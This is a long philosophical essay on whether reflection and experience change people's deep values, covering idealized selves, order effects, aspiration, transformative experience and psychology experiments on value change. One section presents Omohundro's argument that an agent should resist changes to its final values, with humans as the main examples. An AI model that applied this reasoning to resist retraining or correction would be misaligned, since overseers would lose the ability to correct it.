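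Connie Rosati questions whether the wants of a person's ideal self have authority over the actual person. In a review of her 1995 paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her ideal self needs empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care what the empathetic version of her wants. Likewise, an imaginary chocolate lover's choice of chocolate pie doesn't oblige someone who hates chocolate to order it. Rosati also doubts that such an ideal self is possible, because anyone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of complete insensitivity from the inside would be so changeable that she would have no standpoint from which to prefer either.

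Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything, and that Rosati might accept one who knows as much as the real woman could learn. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason to listen to someone who is, but Rosati's objection still stands if she has no such wish.

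The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It can't explain why, except to say that this is a little like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. The being insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith sees no fact that would show whether the being is wise or has become an alien.

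Carlsmith's main worry is how to choose the procedure for idealizing a person. Reading a certain novel might turn any altruist into an egoist without telling her anything false, so we have to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. If we use her present attitudes to decide, those may be confused or mistaken too. If we use her idealized attitudes, the definition is circular, and almost any procedure could produce a self who approves of it. For example, a woman brainwashed into loving paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves can be advisers but not authorities, and that a person sometimes has to choose what to value instead of trying to discover it.

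The objections are stronger the further the ideal self is from the real one. Lonnie should obviously listen to someone who knows he is dehydrated, because they both want him to feel better. Fred would probably accept the advice about Steve if someone took him through it patiently. But the being with the mirrors can appeal to nothing Carlsmith now cares about except his general respect for knowledge and intelligence.

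### Revising the same values in two orders

Rawls accepted that the views a person ends up with may depend on the course her reflection takes. This can happen even if she never makes a mistake by her own standards, as a small example shows.

Ines cares about loyalty to her friends, honesty and kindness, with strengths of 4, 5 and 6 respectively. She thinks about two cases. In one, a friend who skipped work asks her to tell his boss that he was ill, so loyalty conflicts with honesty. In the other, her dying aunt asks whether the aunt's estranged son has phoned. He hasn't, so honesty conflicts with kindness. In each case Ines sides with the stronger value. She comes to care about that value more because she has seen what it matters for, so it gains 2 points, and the value she decided against loses 2.

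| | Loyalty | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Friend first:** honesty beats loyalty | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| then the aunt: honesty beats kindness | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| **Aunt first:** kindness beats honesty | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| then the friend: loyalty beats honesty | 6 | 1 | 8 |

She ends up telling the truth to everyone if she thinks about her friend first, but lying to both the boss and the aunt if she thinks about her aunt first. Both results are stable, because going over the cases again only strengthens the value she settled on. Either way, she has considered the same cases by the same rule and can approve of her reasoning when she looks back on it.

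The order in which someone learns evidence about facts doesn't affect her conclusion if she updates by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her odds by a number for each piece of evidence, and 3 × ½ is the same as ½ × 3. If reflection only uncovered values that were already there, the order shouldn't matter either, as long as Ines reasoned well and considered everything.

Order can matter when a person judges each case with values that the last one changed, which is how Dewey and Taylor thought people learn. It doesn't always matter, since if honesty had started at 9 it would have won in either order. One might object that she should have judged both cases by her original strengths. She would then tell the boss the truth and lie to her aunt, whichever she thought about first, but she would only be applying her existing values, not revising them.

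Ines ranks kindness above loyalty at the start and at the end of both routes, so it's reasonable to say that she valued kindness more before she reflected. She had not settled where honesty ranked until she thought about it. If her deepest values are the ones that any careful course of reflection would leave her with, she may have fewer of them than she supposes, and she would have to settle the rest herself.

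Researchers have used computer simulations to study how often this happens. Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) used Beisbart and colleagues' model and found that reflection didn't lead to a unique result, though it increased agreement between agents who started with different views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) used a model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria. These simulated agents are much simpler than people, but experiments have found that order affects the moral judgments of real people too, including professional philosophers.

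Philosophers also still disagree about idealization. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) returns to the question of how what an informed self wants could be a plain natural fact and still have any normative force for the actual person. Proving that everyone's reflection converges wouldn't fully answer that question. If every route of reflection led Ines to value honesty, she could still ask whether human minds simply have a weakness for it, like the imagined weakness for counting grass.

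### Protecting the values one has

If reflection could turn a person into someone she would now dislike, she may have a reason to avoid reflecting. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent judges any change to its values by how well the change serves the values it has now, and the change will usually serve them badly. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would be delighted, but the present agent wants books to survive, so it should resist the change.

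The same reasoning applies to a father who rates a year of looking after his daughter at 100 and a year of neglecting her at 10. A pill would make him indifferent to her and so cheerful that he would rate the year of neglect at 200. The 200 doesn't count because he is deciding now, while he still cares about her. He would have a reason to take the pill only if he already cared more about his own cheerfulness than about his daughter.

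Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose values are partly about what its own values should be. The argument also applies only to final values. An agent should be glad to lose an instrumental value that rests on a mistake, as the woman with the bad back was when she gave up swimming.

People sometimes guard their values against change. Parents in strict religious communities keep television out of the house. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows he may become more selfish with age, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to.

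But most people take jobs, move abroad and have children without trying to protect their current values. One reason is that they don't fit Omohundro's description of an agent. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to a mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that human beings "don't run on expected utility at all". Someone with Ines's values has no single ranking to protect until she has thought about her friend and her aunt. People also find it hard to foresee changes in their values. A new lawyer who would refuse a pill that made her care only about money may still end up that way over fifteen years, because no single case or colleague seems to make much difference.

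Others have a better reason for leaving their values unguarded: they think some of them may be wrong. Huck would have been right to suspect his sense of duty. A person who wants to be fair, not just to live by her present idea of fairness, has a reason to welcome arguments that might change that idea. Her openness is one of her present values, so Omohundro's argument doesn't count against it. She does run a risk, though, which is greater for someone already confident about what matters than for someone who has hardly begun to think about it.

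The altruist deciding whether to read Carlsmith's novel could first ask a friend to summarise the case for egoism. If the summary makes her reconsider, she has a reason to read the book. If the book could change her values only by having her spend three hundred pages with a charming egoist, she might decide not to read it. But if she refuses everything that could change her without an argument, she will also miss some good influences, because many people come to love poetry or music by spending time with someone who already does.

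## Coming to value something new

Suppose a student who finds symphonies dull signs up for a music appreciation course. If she wants good marks, or wants to seem cultured, she is serving values she already has. If none of her present values gives her a reason to take the course, she seems to be acting on a whim. Either way, it is hard to see what reason she could have for trying to love music for its own sake.

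*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts the general puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. A new value either follows from a person's old values or it doesn't. If it follows, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she got it by accident or from other people, so she didn't bring about the change herself. Finding that something she hates is the means to an end she cares about doesn't help, because she could give up the end instead. If she cares more about the end, her old values decided her choice. If she doesn't, nothing explains it.

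If a person's new values follow from her old ones, the fact that she created the old ones too does not settle whether she changed herself. We would still have to ask how she got those, and would eventually reach a small child who could not have created any values. The puzzle is hardest for deep values, because a new superficial value can at least be justified by the value it rests on.

Callard doesn't think reflection is enough to make someone value something new. A feminist might conclude from her other values that she ought to care about a kind of political activism. She would then have a new belief about what she should value, but would still be indifferent to the activism. She could train herself to care, as people join a gym hoping to start liking exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and thinks it only serves the value that prompted it, such as health.

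### Acting on a partial grasp of a good

Callard's solution is that people can have an inkling of a value before they fully grasp it. She calls working to acquire such a value aspiration. Her main example compares two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class. She promises herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony, which someone who already loved music wouldn't need to do.

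*Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016) argues that learning to value something can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. In Callard's example, Jane is embarrassed that grades motivate her and is trying to become someone who doesn't need them. Callard says that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better reason she doesn't fully have yet. One side of this reason appeals to her now, such as a grade or chocolate, and only the person she is trying to become will fully understand the other.

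Callard distinguishes ambition from aspiration. She told the interviewer Richard Marshall that someone who wants to be president or to make a million dollars is ambitious if he believes he knows exactly what he will get out of it. Success changes his circumstances but not what he values. Callard also doesn't count a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" as aspiring, unless the young adult is trying to find something more specific. Ambition can turn into aspiration, for example when a man who took up a career for the salary realises how much he has to learn about why the work is worth doing.

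Jane's ignorance also differs from that of the father who had to decide what being a good father meant. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether to go dancing or stay in, but he knows why he is finishing his work this afternoon. Jane isn't fully sure why she is taking the class, so she isn't fully sure why she is buying a bus pass to get there. She relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is making progress, but she can't leave the job to the teacher the way a patient can leave medicine to a doctor.

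### Letting a later self set the standard

Strawson's puzzle depends on the assumption that if Jane's old and new selves are connected, the old one must supply the standard for the new one. Callard argues the reverse, that Jane's present efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the music lover she is trying to become. The value she acquires can be new because it needn't follow from her old ones, and it isn't an accident because she was working towards it.

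In Callard's account, Jane's present desires and ideas cause what she does, in the ordinary way, so the future is not causing the past. Her later self only provides the standard for judging those desires and ideas. Philosophers often compare a person to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea. Callard accepts the comparison but points out that the crew need not keep the same design and could turn a rowboat into a warship one plank at a time.

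A later self's approval is a risky standard, though, because the woman brainwashed into loving paperclips would also approve of how she turned out. Callard avoids this result by holding that nobody can aspire to a bad value, since aspiration is a kind of learning and "you cannot learn what is not the case". In her view, a would-be gangster is only ambitious for money and power. But then the approval of Jane's later self isn't enough. Music also has to be worth loving, and the theory needs an account of what makes it so. Callard considers whether the value of music guides Jane directly, and answers that pinching herself to stay awake at a concert is a response to music only because of what it is meant to lead to. This explains what Jane is doing, but not why it is an improvement.

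Thomason (2019) worries in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard's idea of a good is too moral. Lemmy Kilmister said his band Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. It is hard to explain what is good about that, but it isn't obvious that a band couldn't aspire to it.

### Whether aspirants need a special kind of reason

Katsafanas thinks ordinary desires explain all of this. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. He ran for those reasons and deliberately tried to enjoy it. Running became easier, and he noticed things he hadn't expected to like, such as the sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. At every stage he had enough reason to run, though the reasons changed.

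Callard argues that a desire can explain only why someone tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to deepen it. Katsafanas answers that people rarely act on one desire at a time, so other desires can explain why she tries to deepen this one. He adds that hardly anyone fully understands her own goals. Jane can intelligibly explain taking a class by saying that music seems valuable and that people she respects love it.

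Wolfson (2024) complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing they are pursuing. If Jane likes something she has heard in a symphony, that can lead her to keep listening, and she has less need for a reason that she will understand only later. This seems right about most people who come to love music, since they usually start by liking a song rather than by respecting an art that bores them.

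These objections don't rule out Jane acquiring a new value on purpose. Katsafanas says he did this with running. He and Callard disagree about what kind of reason explains the change, but on both views a person can come to value for its own sake something she once found tedious.

It is less clear how often people do this deliberately. Thomason imagines getting up early to exercise because she has no other free time, finding the mornings pleasant, and realising one day that she has become a morning person. She also points out that someone in their first weeks of yoga may not know whether they are starting to feel relaxed or only telling themselves so. Callard distinguishes trying from pretending, but the difference may be hard to see until the process is over.

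### Choosing an experience that changes the chooser

Some new values follow from a single decision. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that a person can't rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like.

Paul compares her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her. A person who has never held her own newborn is in the same position. She can't use the expected-value formula, because she doesn't know what value to give to having a child. Staying childless doesn't avoid the problem, since she would still be comparing that life with one she can't imagine.

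Having a child may change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Parenthood is often both. Hanson says he learned how much he loved his children only by living with them.

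Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before having it. According to *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a person can estimate the value of a new experience partly from its resemblance to ones she has had. Sharadin (2015) also argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Suppose a woman has looked after her nephew for a month and thinks there is a 60% chance that she would rate parenthood at 90 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 30. Parenthood's expected value is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, which she can compare with her rating of life without children.

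Callard objects that Paul treats the decision to have a child as a leap off a cliff. As Thomason explains, Callard thinks people become parents gradually. They watch other people's children, fantasise, and try to picture themselves in charge of one, so they have begun to learn the value of parenthood before they decide. According to Hartman's *Book Review*, Callard also defends grief over infertility as rational. Such grief would be hard to understand if childless people had no grasp of what they were missing.

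In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposes that people can choose for the sake of discovery. A woman could have a child because she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become, or decline because she doesn't want to find out. Some people do choose this way. But nobody would break both legs to find out what that is like, so people can't decide by the wish for discovery alone, without some idea of whether the discovery will be good.

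### Weighing past, present and future selves

Estimating how she would feel as a parent still leaves the woman with a difficulty. The rating of 90 is one she would give after parenthood had changed her, and she may not share it now. Richard Pettigrew, a British philosopher, proposes a way to deal with this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). For each option, she takes the ratings that her past, present and future selves would give it and works out a weighted average:

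value of option = (past weight × past rating) + (present weight × present rating) + (future weight × future rating)

The weights add up to 1. The future rating of each option comes from the self she would be if she chose it. Here are some invented ratings for a woman who longed for children at twenty, now slightly prefers her freedom, and would probably be glad of whichever life she chose:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
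|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 70 | 40 | 90 | 66 | 53 |
| Stay childless | 40 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

She should have a child if her present and future selves count equally, but not if her present self counts for much more. She also has to put all the ratings on one scale, so that 90 means the same to her as a parent as it does now. Pettigrew suggests fixing the scale with things that all her selves value equally.

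Pettigrew's method gives a worrying answer about the father and the pill that would make him happy to neglect his daughter. With equal weights, his present rating of 10 for the year of neglect and his drugged self's rating of 200 average 105, which is more than the 100 he would give to a year of looking after her. He could lower the average to 86 by giving his drugged self a weight of 0.4, because the two selves have so little in common. But some parents also have little in common with the people they were before having children, and nobody thinks they should have ignored what they would come to feel. To distinguish the two cases, the father probably has to judge, using his present values, that loving his daughter is better than not caring about her. The method combines the ratings, but much depends on the weights, which people have to choose for themselves.

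### Callard and Hanson on changing one's own values

In the conversation on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson argues that people pick up their values quickly and carelessly from parents, films and friends, so they should be willing to replace some of them. He wants a "portfolio of tools" for this. A person can compare her choices in similar cases and remove inconsistencies. She can think through where a value leads and pull back if the consequences are horrible. She can also spend time with people whose values are very different from hers. Someone whose past inquiries have often changed her a great deal should expect more big changes and look for methods that can produce them.

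Callard answers that consistency only makes "the math of your desires work out". She might notice that her love of buying dresses conflicts with her wish for space in her bedroom, but consistency doesn't determine which she should give up. She will keep whichever she cares about more, so what matters most to her stays the same. As for keeping company with people who have very different values, she says we tend to hate them.

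She thinks doubt works for beliefs because a person can ask whether a belief is true and reject it if it isn't. Wanting to stay up late isn't true or false, and she may wish she didn't want to but still want to. People change their values mainly by adding to them: they come to appreciate something more fully, and older values then fade. When she reads the philosopher Michel Foucault, she expects the book to change her view of what a good idea is, rather than just checking whether he has any.

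Hanson thinks adding and subtracting are two descriptions of the same change in weights, a claim that his and Callard's own histories help to test. Callard can explain why she stopped caring about books as objects only by saying she came to see that she really valued the ideas in them. When Hanson describes losing interest in the usual marks of status, Callard says the important change was that he came to care about having insights. But Hanson also remembers meeting high-status people and finding that they got less out of their status than he had hoped. That disappointment could have weakened his interest even if he had found nothing better, so the change seems to have been partly subtraction.

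Hanson's decision to put adaptiveness ahead of libertarianism is a harder case for Callard. She could say that he had valued adaptiveness more all along, so nothing fundamental changed. But if he had never ranked the two before they came into conflict, then looking for consistency made him decide which mattered more to him instead of just revealing it.

Callard's method has an advantage when two people care about different things. Hanson describes an older American who wants to preserve the country he grew up in, while younger people feel no attachment to it. Unless their indifference is inconsistent with something else they value, he can't argue them out of it. He could still show them what he loves about that country, and if they already like it a little, they might try to see more in it.

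### Whether the new value was there all along

In another conversation, *Aspiration*, from Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson suggests that people who seem to acquire values are only discovering what they already liked. For example, a man who is sure he dislikes mushrooms might enjoy a lasagne with a few in it, then a mushroom sauce, and finally a plate of nothing but mushrooms. He would have liked them years earlier if he had tried them.

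Callard accepts that people sometimes like something new because it suits values they already had. If Hanson already liked quiet streets and well-spaced lights, and discovers that Paris has them, his values haven't changed. But if he had always hated cities and walking at night, and Paris taught him to like both, she thinks he has learned to value something new. He must have had the potential to like them, but that is true of anything anyone ever does. It doesn't mean he already valued them, just as a pupil's ability to learn a theorem doesn't mean he already believed it.

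Music seems closer to the theorem than to the mushrooms, because hearing it once isn't enough. What Jane comes to hear depends on months of practice and on who teaches her. With a different teacher, she might have come to love jazz, or given up.

A more plausible suggestion is that Jane is applying an older and more general value, such as a wish to understand things. Callard partly invites this suggestion when she says that a new desire can be the fullest expression of an old one, and that Socrates tried to show the ambitious young Alcibiades that his desire to rule the world was really a desire for wisdom. But Alcibiades never became a philosopher. If the same ambition can lead one man to wisdom and another to conquest, it isn't already a desire for either, and saying that Alcibiades "really" wanted wisdom is no more informative than saying that Garry wanted pleasure when he took up poetry.

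Kubala's test is more useful here. If Jane wanted only to understand something difficult, she would switch to chemistry without any sense of loss as soon as it offered more to understand. She might well do so in her first month. If she would miss the music twenty years later, it has become a final value for her, as the sea did for Allport's banker. It is also a deep value if it is now her reason for living near a concert hall or keeping her evenings free.

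A person can gain a deep value without revising the ones she already has, as Jane may have done in coming to love music. Parenthood more often forces a revision. Callard mentions people who were fiercely attached to their independence and became wonderful parents. A woman who used to judge every job and relationship by how free it left her may now judge her freedom by whether it is good for her son. If she worked towards that change and endorses it, she has revised a deep value. She probably needed some older value to start from, such as affection for her nieces or admiration for her own mother, but those values didn't determine how much she would come to care about a child of her own.

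## Experiments on whether reflection changes values

A woman who says that motherhood changed what matters most to her may be right, but nobody measured her values beforehand or knows how they would have developed if she had stayed childless. Experimenters can measure people's values, ask a randomly chosen group to think about a question, and compare that group with the rest. But the thinking usually lasts less than an hour, and few experimenters check whether the effect lasts a year.

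Someone's answers may change because she has learned a fact, applied an old value to a new case, or now ranks one of her values above another. A deep value has changed only if she now justifies her other values differently, and hardly any experiments measure that directly.

### Rokeach's experiments on freedom and equality

In the late 1960s the American psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change students' values by showing them that they were inconsistent. He thought a person has thousands of attitudes to particular things but only a few dozen values, which determine many of those attitudes. He therefore expected a change in a value to change attitudes and behaviour too.

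*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure in detail. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and salvation, by importance. They then saw the average ranking from 298 students at the same university, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter remarked that students seemed to care much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

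Next, the students said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement, and saw a second table showing that students who had joined civil rights demonstrations ranked equality fifth, while those who didn't sympathise with the movement ranked it seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights cared about their own freedom but not other people's. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with the tables and said how satisfied they were with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

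Rokeach tested both groups again three times. In his main experiment, the two values rose by the following number of places:

| Time since the session | Equality, experimental group | Equality, control group | Freedom, experimental group | Freedom, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.91 | 0.68 | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| 3–5 months | 2.30 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| 15–17 months | 2.68 | 0.32 | 1.59 | 0.22 |

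A rise of 2.68 places would move equality from eleventh in a student's ranking to between eighth and ninth. That change is modest, but remarkably, a single session still had an effect more than a year later, when 323 students remained in the study. Students in the experimental group were also more likely to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Rokeach recorded such behaviour for up to 21 months. Joining an organisation is better evidence than another questionnaire, because students had less reason to think an experimenter was watching.

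In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube put the same idea into a half-hour television programme and broadcast it in one part of Washington State but not another. People who watched it without interruption later gave more money to related causes. This is weaker evidence than the student experiment, because people could choose whether to watch.

Rokeach thought that the students already saw themselves as fair-minded, felt dissatisfied when their rankings didn't fit this picture, and changed them. McLellan adds that an experimenter can't realistically give people a new picture of themselves. If this is right, the students gave equality a higher priority because they already wanted to be fair, and that wish didn't change. Callard considers this sort of change shallow. But someone can want to be fair without having decided how much equality matters, just as Ines cared about honesty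 before she knew where it ranked. The session may have led some students to decide this for the first time.

Freedom rose too, which is odd because the experimenter had criticised students for ranking it so far above equality. Most students had not ranked freedom first, so they may have moved it up after learning how highly their fellow students valued it. They can't have moved equality up for the same reason, because the average student ranked it eleventh.

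McLellan tested 300 white students to find out which parts of the session mattered, and tested them again four weeks later. One group saw both tables but had to interpret them without help. Another group heard the experimenter's interpretation but didn't see how other students had ranked the values. Neither group's ranking of freedom or equality changed significantly. McLellan thinks people avoid noticing that they fall short of their own standards, so somebody has to point it out. The students may also have been reacting to an accusation of selfishness. Experimenters tried the same argument with happiness in place of freedom and labour unions in place of civil rights, a topic on which few students can have felt ashamed of their views, and rankings changed no more than in a control group.

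The method also doesn't work in every direction. Waddell tried to persuade Black students to rank "a world at peace" lower and "black value system" higher. The effect appeared the same day but was gone three weeks later. McLellan suggests these students may not have thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so the argument never showed them an inconsistency.

Hollen, another member of the Michigan State group, looked at what happens to attitudes when a value they depend on changes. Students read part of a speech about the importance of "a world of beauty" and then ranked that value higher. Their attitudes to particular things also changed, and the changes were closely related to how useful they thought those things were for achieving a beautiful world. One would expect this if the attitudes were superficial and depended on the love of beauty. The changes were still there a month later, but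 Hollen retested only some of the students and didn't choose them at random.

Rokeach's method has also helped people lose weight. In *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss*, researchers randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to be told that successful dieters value wisdom more than happiness, to join a discussion group, or to receive no treatment. The first group lost more weight over two months and kept it off for another year. They also came to rank wisdom higher relative to happiness, which seemed to explain the weight loss. But wanting to be thinner gave them a reason to change their ranking that had little to do with wisdom.

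### Values that people have never had to defend

Most people think equality and helping others are important, but few have heard anyone argue that they aren't. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that people therefore hold such values without arguments ready for them. They tested this by asking people to write down their reasons for thinking particular values important or unimportant. If people already had good reasons, writing them down should have done little to change how important they considered those values.

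People's ratings of the values changed. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only when Maio and Olson hadn't first given people some arguments for the values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of 25 experiments, reports that people tended to rate values such as helpfulness and equality higher after thinking about their reasons for holding them.

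Other experiments in the review show that a value is easy to attack when people have no arguments for it. Kevin Blankenship and colleagues found that a message against equality made people less favourable to it and less confident in their opinion. Mark Bernard and colleagues found that people could protect the value by preparing arguments. After reading an essay attacking equality, people who had first written arguments for it, or answers to arguments against it, rated it about half a standard deviation higher than people who hadn't prepared. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) also report in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* that people are more likely to act on a value when they have reasons for it in mind than when they are merely reminded of it.

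A person who has no argument for equality might value it superficially, because everyone around her does, or so deeply that she has no further reason to give, like the man who couldn't say why he hated pain. Maio and Olson's results don't distinguish between these. They do suggest that people partly work out their questionnaire ratings on the spot. If a person's rating changes after a few minutes of thought, her value may have changed, or she may only have noticed more of what she already thought.

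### Whether people can judge without reasons

In an experiment from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tried to rebut people's reasons for their moral judgments. They told 31 students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged every objection. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed out the contraception.

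At the start, 20% of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32% did, so only about four students changed their minds. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still thought it was wrong, and some said they just knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought it showed that moral judgments come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards.

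Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along and didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were from 0 to 100. The claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret scored 83, but the claim that sex wouldn't harm their relationship scored only 25.

Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. Nobody changed their verdict after hearing the counterarguments, and 15 students said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected the sex to have bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about this contradiction, most of the students who had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressed to drop them or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

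In a third study, only 14 of 53 students both believed the story and thought that harmless acts can't be wrong. Four of these 14 had condemned Julie and Mark, and Royzman and colleagues showed them the inconsistency. One decided that the act was acceptable. Another gave up the principle that harmless acts can't be wrong. A third said that he had only been reporting what society thinks, and the last kept both views and admitted that they conflicted. The method of reflective equilibrium allows either of the first two responses, because each makes the person's judgment and principle consistent.

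This is a convincing reply to the claim that most people condemn the siblings for no reason. But the reasons may not have produced the judgments, since someone who already finds incest wrong may be quicker to expect harm from it. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, cites a later experiment in which Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund gave people a second task to occupy their attention. They became more dumbfounded, but their judgments and their openness to persuasion stayed the same, which suggests that the judgments didn't depend on the reasons they gave. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when they had to justify a judgment of a person who did something offensive but harmless than when they had to justify a judgment of the act. Some people may actually be objecting to what the act suggests about the person's character.

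Neither side shows that the disapproval can't change. The interviews lasted minutes, and a student who failed to answer an interviewer could still change her mind weeks later. Haidt accepts that people often change their judgments after talking to others, though he thinks they seldom do so by reasoning alone.

### Judging the same cases in a different order

If people judge hard cases by settled values, it shouldn't matter which case they think about first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* with 324 professional philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The cases everyone judged included two versions of the runaway trolley problem. In one, someone diverts the trolley with a switch, and in the other, someone pushes a man in front of it.

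People who thought about the push first were more likely to condemn using the switch as well, presumably because they had just condemned something similar. People who started with the switch were more likely to treat the two cases differently. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, such as that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect.

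In another study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some people to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect of order.

These experiments don't show that anyone's deep values changed. All the participants probably cared about saving lives and about not killing, both before and after, but they changed how they applied those values to a case in which the two conflict. Still, the principles a philosopher accepts are supposed to be the product of long reflection. If ten minutes with a questionnaire can shift them, a philosopher who feels that her principles and judgments agree should wonder whether considering the cases in a different order would have led her to different principles. The experiments also don't show how long the shift lasts. A philosopher might return to her usual view the next morning,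 which would mean that her values are more stable than her answers suggest.

### Teaching students about eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether philosophical argument affects what people do. They randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read an article about either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Students could also watch a related video, and they spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small class.

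In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards the share fell to 45% among the students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the rest.

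A drop from 52% to 45% could mean that all the students bought slightly less meat, or that about one in seven of the meat-eaters gave it up and the others bought as much as before. These two results would have very different implications for whether reflection changes deep values. The students might also have eaten more meat at home, which the receipts would not show.

The researchers repeated the study with 730 students, half of whom also saw footage from factory farms. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, but didn't change among students who hadn't taken the classes. This comparison is less reliable than the first, because students weren't randomly assigned to the classes. Other attempts to get people to eat less meat have usually been less successful. Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomised studies, with about 87,000 participants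 in total, and found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations.

In the article used in the second study, the philosopher James Rachels argues from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Nearly all the students would have accepted that already. They learned how farms treat animals, and perhaps saw for the first time that the principle applied to what they ate. So the class, like the sermons that helped turn British readers against slavery, probably changed people's beliefs and how they applied a value they already had. A few students may have started to care about pigs for the pigs' own sake, as Anna perhaps did, but we can't tell that from their receipts.

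### Conversations with voters

In 2015 *Science* retracted a famous paper reporting that short doorstep conversations had greatly increased support for gay marriage. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow had found signs that one of its authors had invented the data. The next year, Broockman and Kalla published *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, which reported a real experiment of this kind.

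Canvassers in Miami visited 501 voters at home and talked with each about either transgender people or recycling, chosen at random. In the conversations about transgender people, which took about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when they were judged for being different, and to consider whether this helped them understand what transgender people go through. Three months later, these voters still felt warmer towards transgender people than the recycling group did. Broockman and Kalla say the difference was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012.

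Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three more, in which canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places about either unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In one of them, some canvassers used only arguments, which had no detectable effect on voters' views of immigrants. Canvassers who also exchanged stories with voters, without judging them, changed those views for at least four months. The effect was about 0.08 standard deviations. In a random pair with one voter from each group, the voter who had exchanged stories would be the more accepting about 52% of the time.

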